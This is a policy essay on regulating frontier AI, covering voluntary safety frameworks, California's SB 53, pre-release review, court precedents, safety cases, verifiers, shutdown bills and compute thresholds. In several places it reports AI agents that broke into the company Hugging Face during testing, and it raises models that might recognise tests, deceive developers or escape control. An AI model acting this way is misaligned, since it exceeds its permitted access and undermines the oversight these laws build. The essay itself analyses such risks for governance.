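Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, but it is also the best argument against relying on voluntary frameworks, because every developer can make it at any time and each judges for itself how far ahead it is. A law that applied to all developers could satisfy a company that would accept a pause only if its competitors had to pause too, which no single company's promise can do.

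SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made the change, but did not prevent it. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with the act, so dropping a promise from its voluntary policy does not necessarily change the framework that California enforces. Even if a developer materially changes the framework the act requires, it only has to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, and nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing.

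The act also does not settle which version of its framework a company must follow during the 30 days it has to publish a change. Suppose a company loosens a threshold on March 1, releases a model under the looser threshold on March 5, and publishes the new text on March 30. On the day of the release, the public could read only the old framework, which would have forbidden the release.

### How the frameworks scored

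In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the commitments in twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement with each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The study's "peer ceiling" is the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. For example, if one company scored 75% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 0% and 50%, their averages would be 37.5% and 25%, but the peer ceiling would be 62.5%. For the real frameworks, the peer ceiling was 54%, three times the median.

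| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The peer ceiling is more useful than the overall scores because a company can't easily call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can copy practices from older industries and don't need a scientific breakthrough. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

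Nearly all the companies shared some weaknesses. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks nobody has thought of yet, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. For loss of control, line (D) in the invented release, the frameworks usually described research the company hoped to do rather than safeguards it would apply. Passages about drastic steps like pausing development often used phrases such as "may consider", and the frameworks often left unclear who had the final decision.

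Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools for improving risk management than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. They add that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53.

The benchmark came from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study, so a score of 34% partly measures how close a company comes to one group's ideal. The study checked whether companies had written down each commitment, but didn't assess how good the commitments were or what the companies do in practice. A company could therefore raise its score by adding paragraphs that change nothing in practice. But SB 53 also enforces what companies have written, so the scores are a fair guide to how much there was to enforce.

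### The harms that companies leave out

Developers also choose which harms their frameworks cover. In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, published in The Future of Being Human, Andrew Maynard compares the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He uses "orphan risks" to mean risks that matter to society but that companies' risk management processes don't cover.

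His main example is persuasion. In its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk, each on a scale from low to critical: cybersecurity, weapons, model autonomy and persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion because, it said, persuasion didn't fit a framework for severe harms, which OpenAI now defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and its investigations of misuse. These were real measures, but they had no published thresholds, and OpenAI had not committed in advance to any particular response.

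In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Its list of risks included harmful manipulation, which covers much of the same ground. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in the meantime. The difference was that regulators now had a say in the list. He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects and those regulators select for it.

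The European rules are probably the main reason OpenAI included harmful manipulation. It is a compulsory risk under the EU Code but falls largely outside the definition of catastrophe in California's SB 53, so OpenAI could have left it out if only SB 53 had applied.

California's definition covers smaller disasters than OpenAI's did. The 1,000 deaths in line (A) would fall short of OpenAI's "thousands" but are well above California's threshold.

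Maynard identifies four filters that affect which risks a company includes when it writes its own list: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. All four tend to exclude damage to public trust. The developer can't measure trust, no single event destroys it, an auditor would have nothing to check, and a company that held back a popular product to protect it would lose customers to its rivals.

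A company could reply that a short list is better because a safety team that tracks every risk will handle none of them well. That is a fair reason to leave persuasion out of a framework built around catastrophes, but a weaker reason to have no published commitment on persuasion anywhere else.

Maynard spent two days developing a first version with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then three days rewriting it without the model's help. Anthropic is one of the companies he compares, so readers may want to check his account against the companies' own publications, which are dated and archived.

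### How detailed a framework should be

The strongest case for this form of obligation starts from how little governments know about which policies will work. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a dilemma in which governments may lock in bad policies if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, and it gives public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. The resulting evidence can then inform better laws. Scott Singer, the lead writer, also helped write the report that Governor Newsom requested and that first proposed this approach, so his support for the law is to be expected.

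John Bailey reaches a similar conclusion in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by AEI, a think tank that usually favors free markets. He considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

Both arguments are about how much detail the state should put into the law. How much the developer should put into its framework is a separate question, which the Carnegie report lists among the first choices California has to make in carrying out the act. Consider two versions of the same promise:

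1. "We will apply appropriate safeguards before releasing a model with significant biological capabilities."
2. "If novices using the model complete more than 30% of a set laboratory task, we will not release it until an outside team has tried for 100 hours to get past the safeguards and failed. The head of safety decides, and only the board can overrule her."

An outsider can check the second version but hardly the first. Officials need something like the second if they are to verify compliance and not only trust the developer. Employees need it too, because a whistleblower who reports a breach of the framework must have reasonable cause to believe it occurred.

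Critics usually object that details go out of date. Attackers might find a method that works in the hundred-and-first hour, and the company would still be promising to run a now-worthless test. Publishing the test could also help attackers prepare for it.

Specific rules can go out of date, which is a good objection to putting them in a statute that a legislature may take years to amend. The objection is much weaker for a framework, because a developer can revise it quickly as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Redactions allowed by the act can protect the most sensitive details. Being easy to change makes a framework a weak guarantee, but it also removes the best excuse for making it vague.

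Developers still have an incentive to promise little. A state could weaken that incentive by requiring every framework to specify details such as what result stops a release, who decides and what evidence they must see, while letting each company choose the figures. Companies might choose very different figures, but the public could compare them. New York's new office may be able to require these details under its power to add publication requirements.

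### Voluntary and secret versions in Washington

The federal government has tried to act without a statute. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to develop a process for reviewing frontier models before release. In early August the White House presented the process to the leading companies but decided not to publish it.

Most of what is known about the government's pre-release review comes from people familiar with the discussions. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that developers may voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The review covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, but one source says officials have not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". It seems to exclude models with downloadable weights.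 It reportedly also limits employees' access to a model during the review, which would address internal use, something earlier proposals often neglected.

Secrecy defeats much of the purpose of a framework. A company that didn't take part in the process can't find out whether its next model qualifies, and the public can't tell whether a company that says it cooperated did anything difficult. ARI, which Nolan quotes, compared the document to a rulebook that only the tech companies have read. R Street, a think tank that is generally sceptical of regulation, doesn't usually share ARI's complaints, but its Adam Thierer made the same one, calling the process a "de facto licensing regime".

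De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable, but objects that without published thresholds, deadlines and outcomes, a review depends on relationships and often on politics. No criteria were public at the time of the earlier limits on Anthropic's models, which lasted nineteen days, and OpenAI's, which lasted two weeks. She suggests copying the export rules for encryption, under which the government published the key length that brought a product under control but kept its assessment methods classified. A developer would then know whether the review applied to its model without learning how to beat the tests.

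On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provided for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and that Trump described it as a promise by the companies to "self-police". He also called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

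An outside auditor needs a standard to measure the company against. Auditors in Illinois have the statute and the developer's own framework. A commitment to "robust internal control", a phrase quoted in NDTV Profit's headline about the Accord, doesn't specify how robust the controls must be or which risks they must cover.

By mid-October the White House and some of the leading developers had also released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary path towards self-regulation. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Self-regulation can move faster than a legislature, and companies may share information more freely when they don't fear a fine. But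 the companies decide how much to do, and a company can leave if it finds the commitment too expensive.

These promises may still have some legal effect in California. If a developer announced that it was following the Accord's safety controls when it wasn't, the Attorney General might argue that it had made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. A misleading statement would be easier to prove if the voluntary promise were specific, so companies have a reason to keep these promises vague, the same reason they have with their frameworks.

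### California considers writing more of the text

Support for a stricter law has grown since SB 53 took effect, even among developers. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other organisations' systems. The law would then set the content of this duty instead of leaving it to each developer.

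On November 18, Governor Newsom published recommendations that go much further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline requirements for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors.

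California has already passed two laws that would help with the checking. One establishes a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. The baseline is still only a recommendation. If the legislature adopts it, a developer could no longer avoid a requirement by amending its own framework, but state officials would have to set a baseline for risks that the companies have struggled to define.

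## How a breach of a general duty is shown and punished

Suppose a statute requires frontier developers to take reasonable care, and a regulator thinks one developer tested a model too little. The developer may argue that it could not have known how much testing the law required. If that argument fails, the regulator still has to prove that the testing was inadequate, mostly from the developer's own records. Even then, the ruling may come after the developer has replaced the model and the damage is done. Published guidance would help developers know what the law requires, but it would not speed up the ruling.

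### Why criminal laws need more precision

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process allows courts to strike down a law that is too vague. People must be able to learn beforehand what the law forbids, and officials and juries must not be free to decide cases as they please. Courts are stricter with criminal laws because a person who misreads one can go to prison. They tolerate more vagueness in civil laws about business. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court reasoned that companies can be expected to check the law before they act, and can often ask the regulator what it means.

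In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that gave longer prison terms to people with earlier convictions for crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to estimate the risk in an imagined typical version of the crime, ignoring what the defendant had done. The Court did not object in general to words like "substantial risk" when judges apply them to real conduct.

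A ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe lies in between. The release is real conduct, but judging its risk means guessing the probability of a hypothetical catastrophe. A civil penalty for breaking such a ban would probably survive a challenge. A legislature that wanted prison sentences would be safer imposing them for deliberately defying a specific order.

### Wyndham and the missing firewalls

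Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009. They stole the details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. No federal rule specified how hotels should protect this data, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued under a general ban on "unfair" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that exceeds any benefit to consumers or competition. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers as readable text, used easily guessed passwords and left out firewalls at critical points.

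Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of which security measures the law required. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the company wasn't entitled to a list of them. Wyndham only had to be able to foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair, and it could do that by comparing the likely harm with the cost of better security. The judges accepted that some cases would be close, but didn't consider this one of them. The FTC had recommended many of the missing measures in a 2007 guide, and after the second break-in Wyndham could hardly claim that it hadn't foreseen such a ruling.

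The ruling came before any trial, so no court decided whether Wyndham's security was unfair. The company settled that December. It agreed to run a security programme with yearly audits, but paid no fine.

A general duty to make AI safe could work in the same way against gross failures. A developer that left its model weights on an unprotected server could not defend itself by arguing that no rule mentioned servers. *Wyndham* is less helpful where experts disagree about what works, as they do about safeguards against loss of control. A regulator can reduce this problem with little effort by publishing guidance and explaining its settlements, because a company that ignored them would find it harder to plead ignorance.

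### LabMD and the "reasonable" programme

LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory. Its billing manager installed a file-sharing program on a work computer and exposed a file with personal information on 9,300 people. A security company found the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, the company gave the file to the FTC. In 2016 the FTC ordered LabMD to set up a comprehensive security programme that was "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

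The appeals court in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018) assumed that LabMD's carelessness had been unfair, but it threw out the FTC's order. The judges imagined the FTC later accusing LabMD of disobeying the order. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable programme needs some measure *x*, and LabMD's expert would disagree. The order did not mention *x*, so a judge could not punish LabMD for leaving it out. If the judge added *x* to the order, the same argument would start again over measure *y*, and the court would end up managing LabMD's security.

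*LabMD* and *Wyndham* are compatible. A statute can impose a general duty, but an order to a particular company, which a court can enforce with penalties for contempt, has to specify what the company must do. An order to make a model "reasonably safe" would probably fail, but an order not to give a particular agent internet access until an outside team has tested its containment would have a much better chance. In 2020 the FTC announced that its newer data security orders required specific measures, such as staff training, access controls and encryption.

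The regulator therefore needs enough expertise to choose the measures when it writes such an order.

### SeaWorld and the recognized hazard

In February 2010 an orca named Tilikum dragged the trainer Dawn Brancheau into the water at SeaWorld in Orlando and killed her. No safety rule covered working with orcas, so the Labor Department relied on the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious injury. The department had to prove that there was a hazard, that SeaWorld or its industry recognized it, that it was likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and that a feasible measure would remove or materially reduce it.

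Much of the proof came from SeaWorld's own records. The company had special precautions for Tilikum and had written reports on many earlier incidents with its whales. It argued that its training methods made the work safe enough and that it could not have known the law required more. In *SeaWorld v. Perez* (2014), the appeals court upheld the citation two to one. Keeping trainers behind barriers or at a distance was feasible, since SeaWorld already did this with Tilikum after the death and had kept trainers out of the water with its other whales during shows.

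Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented, arguing that the danger was part of the show, as tackling is part of football and speed is part of motor racing. He noted that the Labor Department did not claim the power to ban tackling or speed in those sports. In his view, an agency could not use a general clause to change what an industry sells. The majority answered that SeaWorld could still put on shows without close contact.

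Frontier developers publish long accounts of how their models might help with weapons or escape control, so a regulator could easily show that they recognize these hazards. Using a company's knowledge as evidence against it could discourage it from looking for dangers, as the threat of negligence suits could. The SeaWorld test reduces this problem because it also counts hazards that the industry recognizes.

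Feasibility would be harder to prove. Kavanaugh's objection is partly persuasive for a model that finds flaws in software, because the ability that makes it dangerous is also what customers pay for. A regulator could follow the majority if it identified a safeguard that left the useful service mostly intact, such as checking who the customers are. If the only effective precaution were not to build the model, the regulator would find little support in *SeaWorld*.

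### Proof through a safety case

In all three cases the government had to build the case against the company. A safety case reverses the work, so that the developer has to show that its system is safe enough, much as British law makes an employer prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Here is a short invented example for a model that users can reach only through the company's website:

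1. *Claim.* For the next six months, nobody without laboratory training will be able to use this model to produce a dangerous pathogen.
2. *Argument.* Novices fail at certain steps unless they get help. The safeguards block that help, and staff would find and close any way around them within a day.
3. *Evidence.* Testers tried 200 times to get past the safeguards and failed every time. Staff caught all 20 bypasses that the company planted to test them.
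4. *Challenge.* An outside reviewer looks for gaps. Were the testers as skilled as real attackers? Could the model have recognized the test and behaved better than usual? What if a thief copies the weights?

The challenge matters most. If the 200 attempts were a fair sample, the true success rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level, so up to 150 of 10,000 real attempts might succeed. The developer would then have to run more tests, narrow its claim or hold the model back.

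A written case also makes a later breach easier to prove, because the regulator no longer has to reconstruct what the company was thinking. It can instead show that the developer never ran the tests described in the case, or that the developer released the model to users the case did not cover.

Britain introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They spread to the offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. A public inquiry recommended that every operator present a safety case to the regulator, and regulations in 1992 required it.

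A safety case can also become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already believes. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had missed the danger. The official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because Nimrods had flown for more than thirty years.

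### The dispute over AI safety cases

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their frameworks. Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. They mainly object that most of this work begins when a model is finished. The developer tests it, finds no dangerous behaviour and concludes that release is safe. Engineers who make a safety case for an aircraft engine rely on decisions they made throughout its design as well as test results, and they keep revising the case until the engine goes out of service.

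They also find faults in the arguments. One published template uses only test results to support the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, and doesn't explain why the results justify the claim. Their own example starts from the claim that a system will not lead to a catastrophe and considers two hazards: help with weapons, and a model that deceives its developers. For each hazard, it sets out controls during development, at release and afterwards, with evidence for each control.

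This is a persuasive criticism of testing only at the end, but the example rests on existing research and does not assess a real model, so it can't show that the fuller method would catch dangers the shorter one misses. Feakins and colleagues also accept that many of the engineers' numerical methods may not transfer to AI. For extinction risks, they fall back on the British test of what is reasonably practicable, which, as discussed earlier, can't determine when a developer has done enough.

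Another critic, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, objects that writing a case encourages people to defend a conclusion when they should be collecting evidence. A good reviewer can counter this, and so can requiring the developer to include the strongest evidence against its own claim.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run may continue. That would answer part of the complaint about timing and cover models that cause harm before anyone releases them, as in the Hugging Face break-in. But a model changes as it trains, so evidence from the tenth week may not hold in the twelfth. Each case would need to state how much further training it covers and which results would stop the run.

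### Who checks the evidence

A regulator with few experts could have outsiders challenge the developer's evidence. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that lawsuits are a poor way to define reasonable care for AI because judges and juries are not experts, and the technology may have changed by the time they reach a verdict.

California's SB 813 is an attempt to use outside experts instead. Its 2025 version would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The act that Governor Newsom signed in 2026 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems. How much a good assessment helps a developer in court depends on whether the amended act kept any of that defence. Where a statute doesn't settle the matter, American courts generally treat compliance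 with an outside standard as evidence of reasonable care, which a jury may still reject.

That is better than immunity. If a certificate ended every lawsuit, developers would look for the most lenient certifier, and a victim could lose her case because of the certifier's mistake. But if a certificate had no legal effect, developers would have less reason to pay for a demanding assessment. A middle course would be to presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

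The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create two layers of checking. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks, as Illinois will require from 2028. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough, as well as whether it had kept its promises.

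The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats a model as "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This brings back the problem of the single number. If the model in the invented release decision had benefits worth $1 billion, it would fail the test at a 1 in a million chance of permanently losing control and pass easily at 1 in a billion, so two honest verifiers with different risk estimates could reach opposite answers.

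The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. It would also lose its licence if its methods became obsolete.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, analyses a framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, which also relies on private verifiers, and questions whether they are the right choice. She argues that the industry of assessors does not yet exist and that, with only about five frontier laboratories, a government team could be faster and more independent. She also points out that an audit against a company's own framework does not test whether its public reports are complete or its redactions justified. In September, a coalition that included ARI (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked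 Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government.

### Fines, damages and orders to stop

Fines punish, damages compensate, and an order to stop can prevent the harm. SeaWorld was fined $7,000 for the hazard that killed Brancheau, a trivial amount for a company of its size. The order to protect trainers mattered much more because it changed how the company worked.

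All three cases were slow. Appeals courts ruled on SeaWorld four years after the death and on Wyndham six years after the last break-in. LabMD's case ended ten years after the security company found the file, and the laboratory had closed by then. Frontier developers release several generations of models in four years. A model that did $2 million of damage a day would do $2.9 billion of damage if a ruling took four years.

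The size of the fine also matters. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million.

The Commission has had this power since August 2, 2026. It can also demand documents, examine a model and, if necessary, require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a provider for refusing access, so a company can't protect itself by withholding records. Providers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

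Fines under the AI Act will probably take years. Under a similar law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later. The Commission's powers to examine and restrict a model may matter sooner, because it can use them while the model is still on sale.

A mistaken order to stop is expensive too. If a developer earns $20 billion a year and half of it depends on one model, a 45-day halt costs about $1.2 billion in revenue. That is worthwhile only if the halt cuts the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by more than 1.2 percentage points. A law that lets an official stop a model therefore has to specify what the official must show first.

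### Who could halt a model in the United States

Congress has several competing answers before it, and none of them is law.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk, in a written finding; a preliminary determination is enough for the first 45 days |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a listed cause |
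| Senate negotiations | The government, subject to challenge in federal court | Undecided |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | A serious incident of a kind the bill covers |
| American AI Security Act | The government, through a review before release | That the developer has not carried out the National Security Agency's recommendations |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. Disobeying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a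 crime. Each order would have to state its restrictions and the conditions for lifting them, which should avoid the defect in *LabMD*. The criminal penalty would also be tied to a specific command, where fair notice is easiest to establish.

Under Anthropic's draft, which Politico reported on October 16, only a judge could order a suspension, though the Commerce Department could ask for one. The listed causes are a biological weapon, a cyberattack and a model's escape from its developer's control. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

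Anthropic has an obvious interest in the question, because US export controls, not a court, limited its models in June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* A judge would protect a company from an official with a political grudge. Judges can also act within a day in an emergency, so the draft's process need not be slow. But under the draft, the Commerce Department would need persuasive evidence before a model was stopped, while under the FRONTIER Act it could stop the model first and defend the decision afterwards. If the harm is irreversible, stopping the model first makes more sense, provided the initial halt is short.

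Both proposals depend on the word "imminent". The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a present risk of deaths that are far off, so publishing a model's weights today could qualify even if the victims would die in 2060. A developer would argue that the ordinary meaning of "imminent" requires the deaths to be near, and a court might well agree. A drafter who wants to protect people in 2060 should state in the text that the deaths need not be near.

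The Senate talks involve Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would create a duty of care to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were considering letting the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. This would work rather like a safety case, because the developer would have to produce the evidence.

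The Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their systems, and defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems offered to other people and incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

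The American AI Security Act has a different gap. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the government would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and that the developer could release it if the government missed the deadline. A deadline protects companies from endless delay, but if the reviewer is understaffed, models can be released without approval. Khan found the same weakness in OpenAI's June framework, under which the evaluator could not block a release at all.

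By the start of December 2026 the FRONTIER Act had not left committee. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reports that the Senate talks were at a standstill in late September. Bills that don't pass by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump can still veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

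### Who could bring a case for future people

People born in 2060 can't sue in 2027, and American federal courts would be reluctant to let anyone sue for them. A claimant there must show a concrete injury of her own that has happened or is about to happen. In *Juliana v. United States*, a climate case, young people and a scientist acting as guardian for future generations sued the government. An appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2020 because it thought judges had no power to grant the remedy the plaintiffs wanted.

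Other courts have been more open. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Philippine Supreme Court allowed children to challenge logging licences on behalf of their own generation and later ones. The children were alive and could have sued for themselves, so the court may not have needed its statement about later generations to decide the case. Courts also routinely appoint guardians for unborn beneficiaries when a family disputes a trust. That works because the trust defines what the unborn are owed, whereas a guardian in an AI case would first have to argue about what they are owed.

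A regulator avoids the problem of standing, as long as the duty does not depend on an injury. The developer breaches the duty by taking too little care, and the regulator can prove this straight away from the developer's conduct. It does not have to wait for the victims to be born, identify them or show that they would have existed anyway.

The weakness is that a regulator can choose not to act. Its officials answer to living voters and ministers, and American courts rarely review an agency's decision to leave a case alone. A separate commissioner for future people could press the regulator, but the commissioner in Wales can only advise. Israel's parliament had a commissioner for future generations from 2001, but future people could not vote to keep the post, and parliament let it lapse after one term of about five years.

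To have real influence over AI developers, a commissioner would need access to their unredacted safety cases and the right to ask a court for an order when the regulator refuses to seek one. The court could then judge the developer's care by the same test as in any other case. The commissioner would need to know only that people in 2060 will not want a preventable catastrophe. This narrow mandate would leave milder disputes about what we owe future generations to politics.

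## Keeping an obligation applicable as capabilities change

An obligation can become outdated as AI capabilities change. Its trigger may no longer cover the dangerous models, its tests may stop measuring anything useful, or a harm may appear that its text does not describe.

### Lines drawn in computing power

The EU and California both use training compute to decide which AI models to cover, but their thresholds have different legal effects. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold, but may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California's threshold of 10^26 operations is fixed,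 so a model below it isn't a frontier model under SB 53, even if it is dangerous.

A fixed compute threshold stops working as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Suppose that in 2026 it takes 10^26 operations to train a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and that this requirement falls threefold a year. After three years, it would be about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, and a new developer could train an equally dangerous model while staying below both thresholds.

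Threefold a year is a reasonable central guess, but estimates vary a lot. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in January 2025 that the improvement had reached about fourfold a year, or a halving every 6 months.

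| Halving time | Yearly fall | Needed after three years, starting from 10^26 | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3 years 11 months |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2 years 3 months |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1 year 8 months |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 6.8 × 10^23 | 1 year 5 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the model escapes California's line almost at once and the EU's within four years.

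The leading developers will mostly stay above both thresholds, because they keep spending more. But more computing power does not always mean a more capable model. The research group Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less computing power than the older and weaker GPT-4.5, although it expected GPT-6 to use more. If Epoch is right, a threshold set between those two amounts would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed the more capable GPT-5.

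Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give an earlier example. In September 2024, shortly before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, which "think" before they answer. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's training-compute threshold. Such models also improve when they get more time to work on a question, which a count of training operations doesn't measure.

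How to count the computing power used to train a model is open to argument. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), but it doesn't mention the computing power one model uses to write training data for another. It also doesn't settle whether a developer must count a training run that failed and had to restart. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit such gaps to stay just under the threshold.

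### Triggers based on the company or the frontier

Their alternative is to cover companies instead of models. In their sample text, a law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A company couldn't escape such a law by training a smaller model, and nobody would have to decide when an update becomes a new model. The company could report regularly on any dangerous ability it found in any of its models. The law could also deal with risks that no single model creates, such as poor protection of a secret training method.

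Spending is a better test than revenue for deciding which developers owe heavier duties. SB 53's heavier duties depend on revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell could train the most powerful model in the world and owe only the lighter duties.

A company might split itself up to stay below the threshold. Courts already know how to deal with this in banking and labour law, and SB 53 adds the revenues of affiliated companies together. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that dangerous abilities will spread to companies too small to meet the threshold. If training costs fell threefold each year, not counting savings from cheaper hardware, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $37 million in three years. They admit they have no very good answer to this. Strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, so they put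 more hope in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

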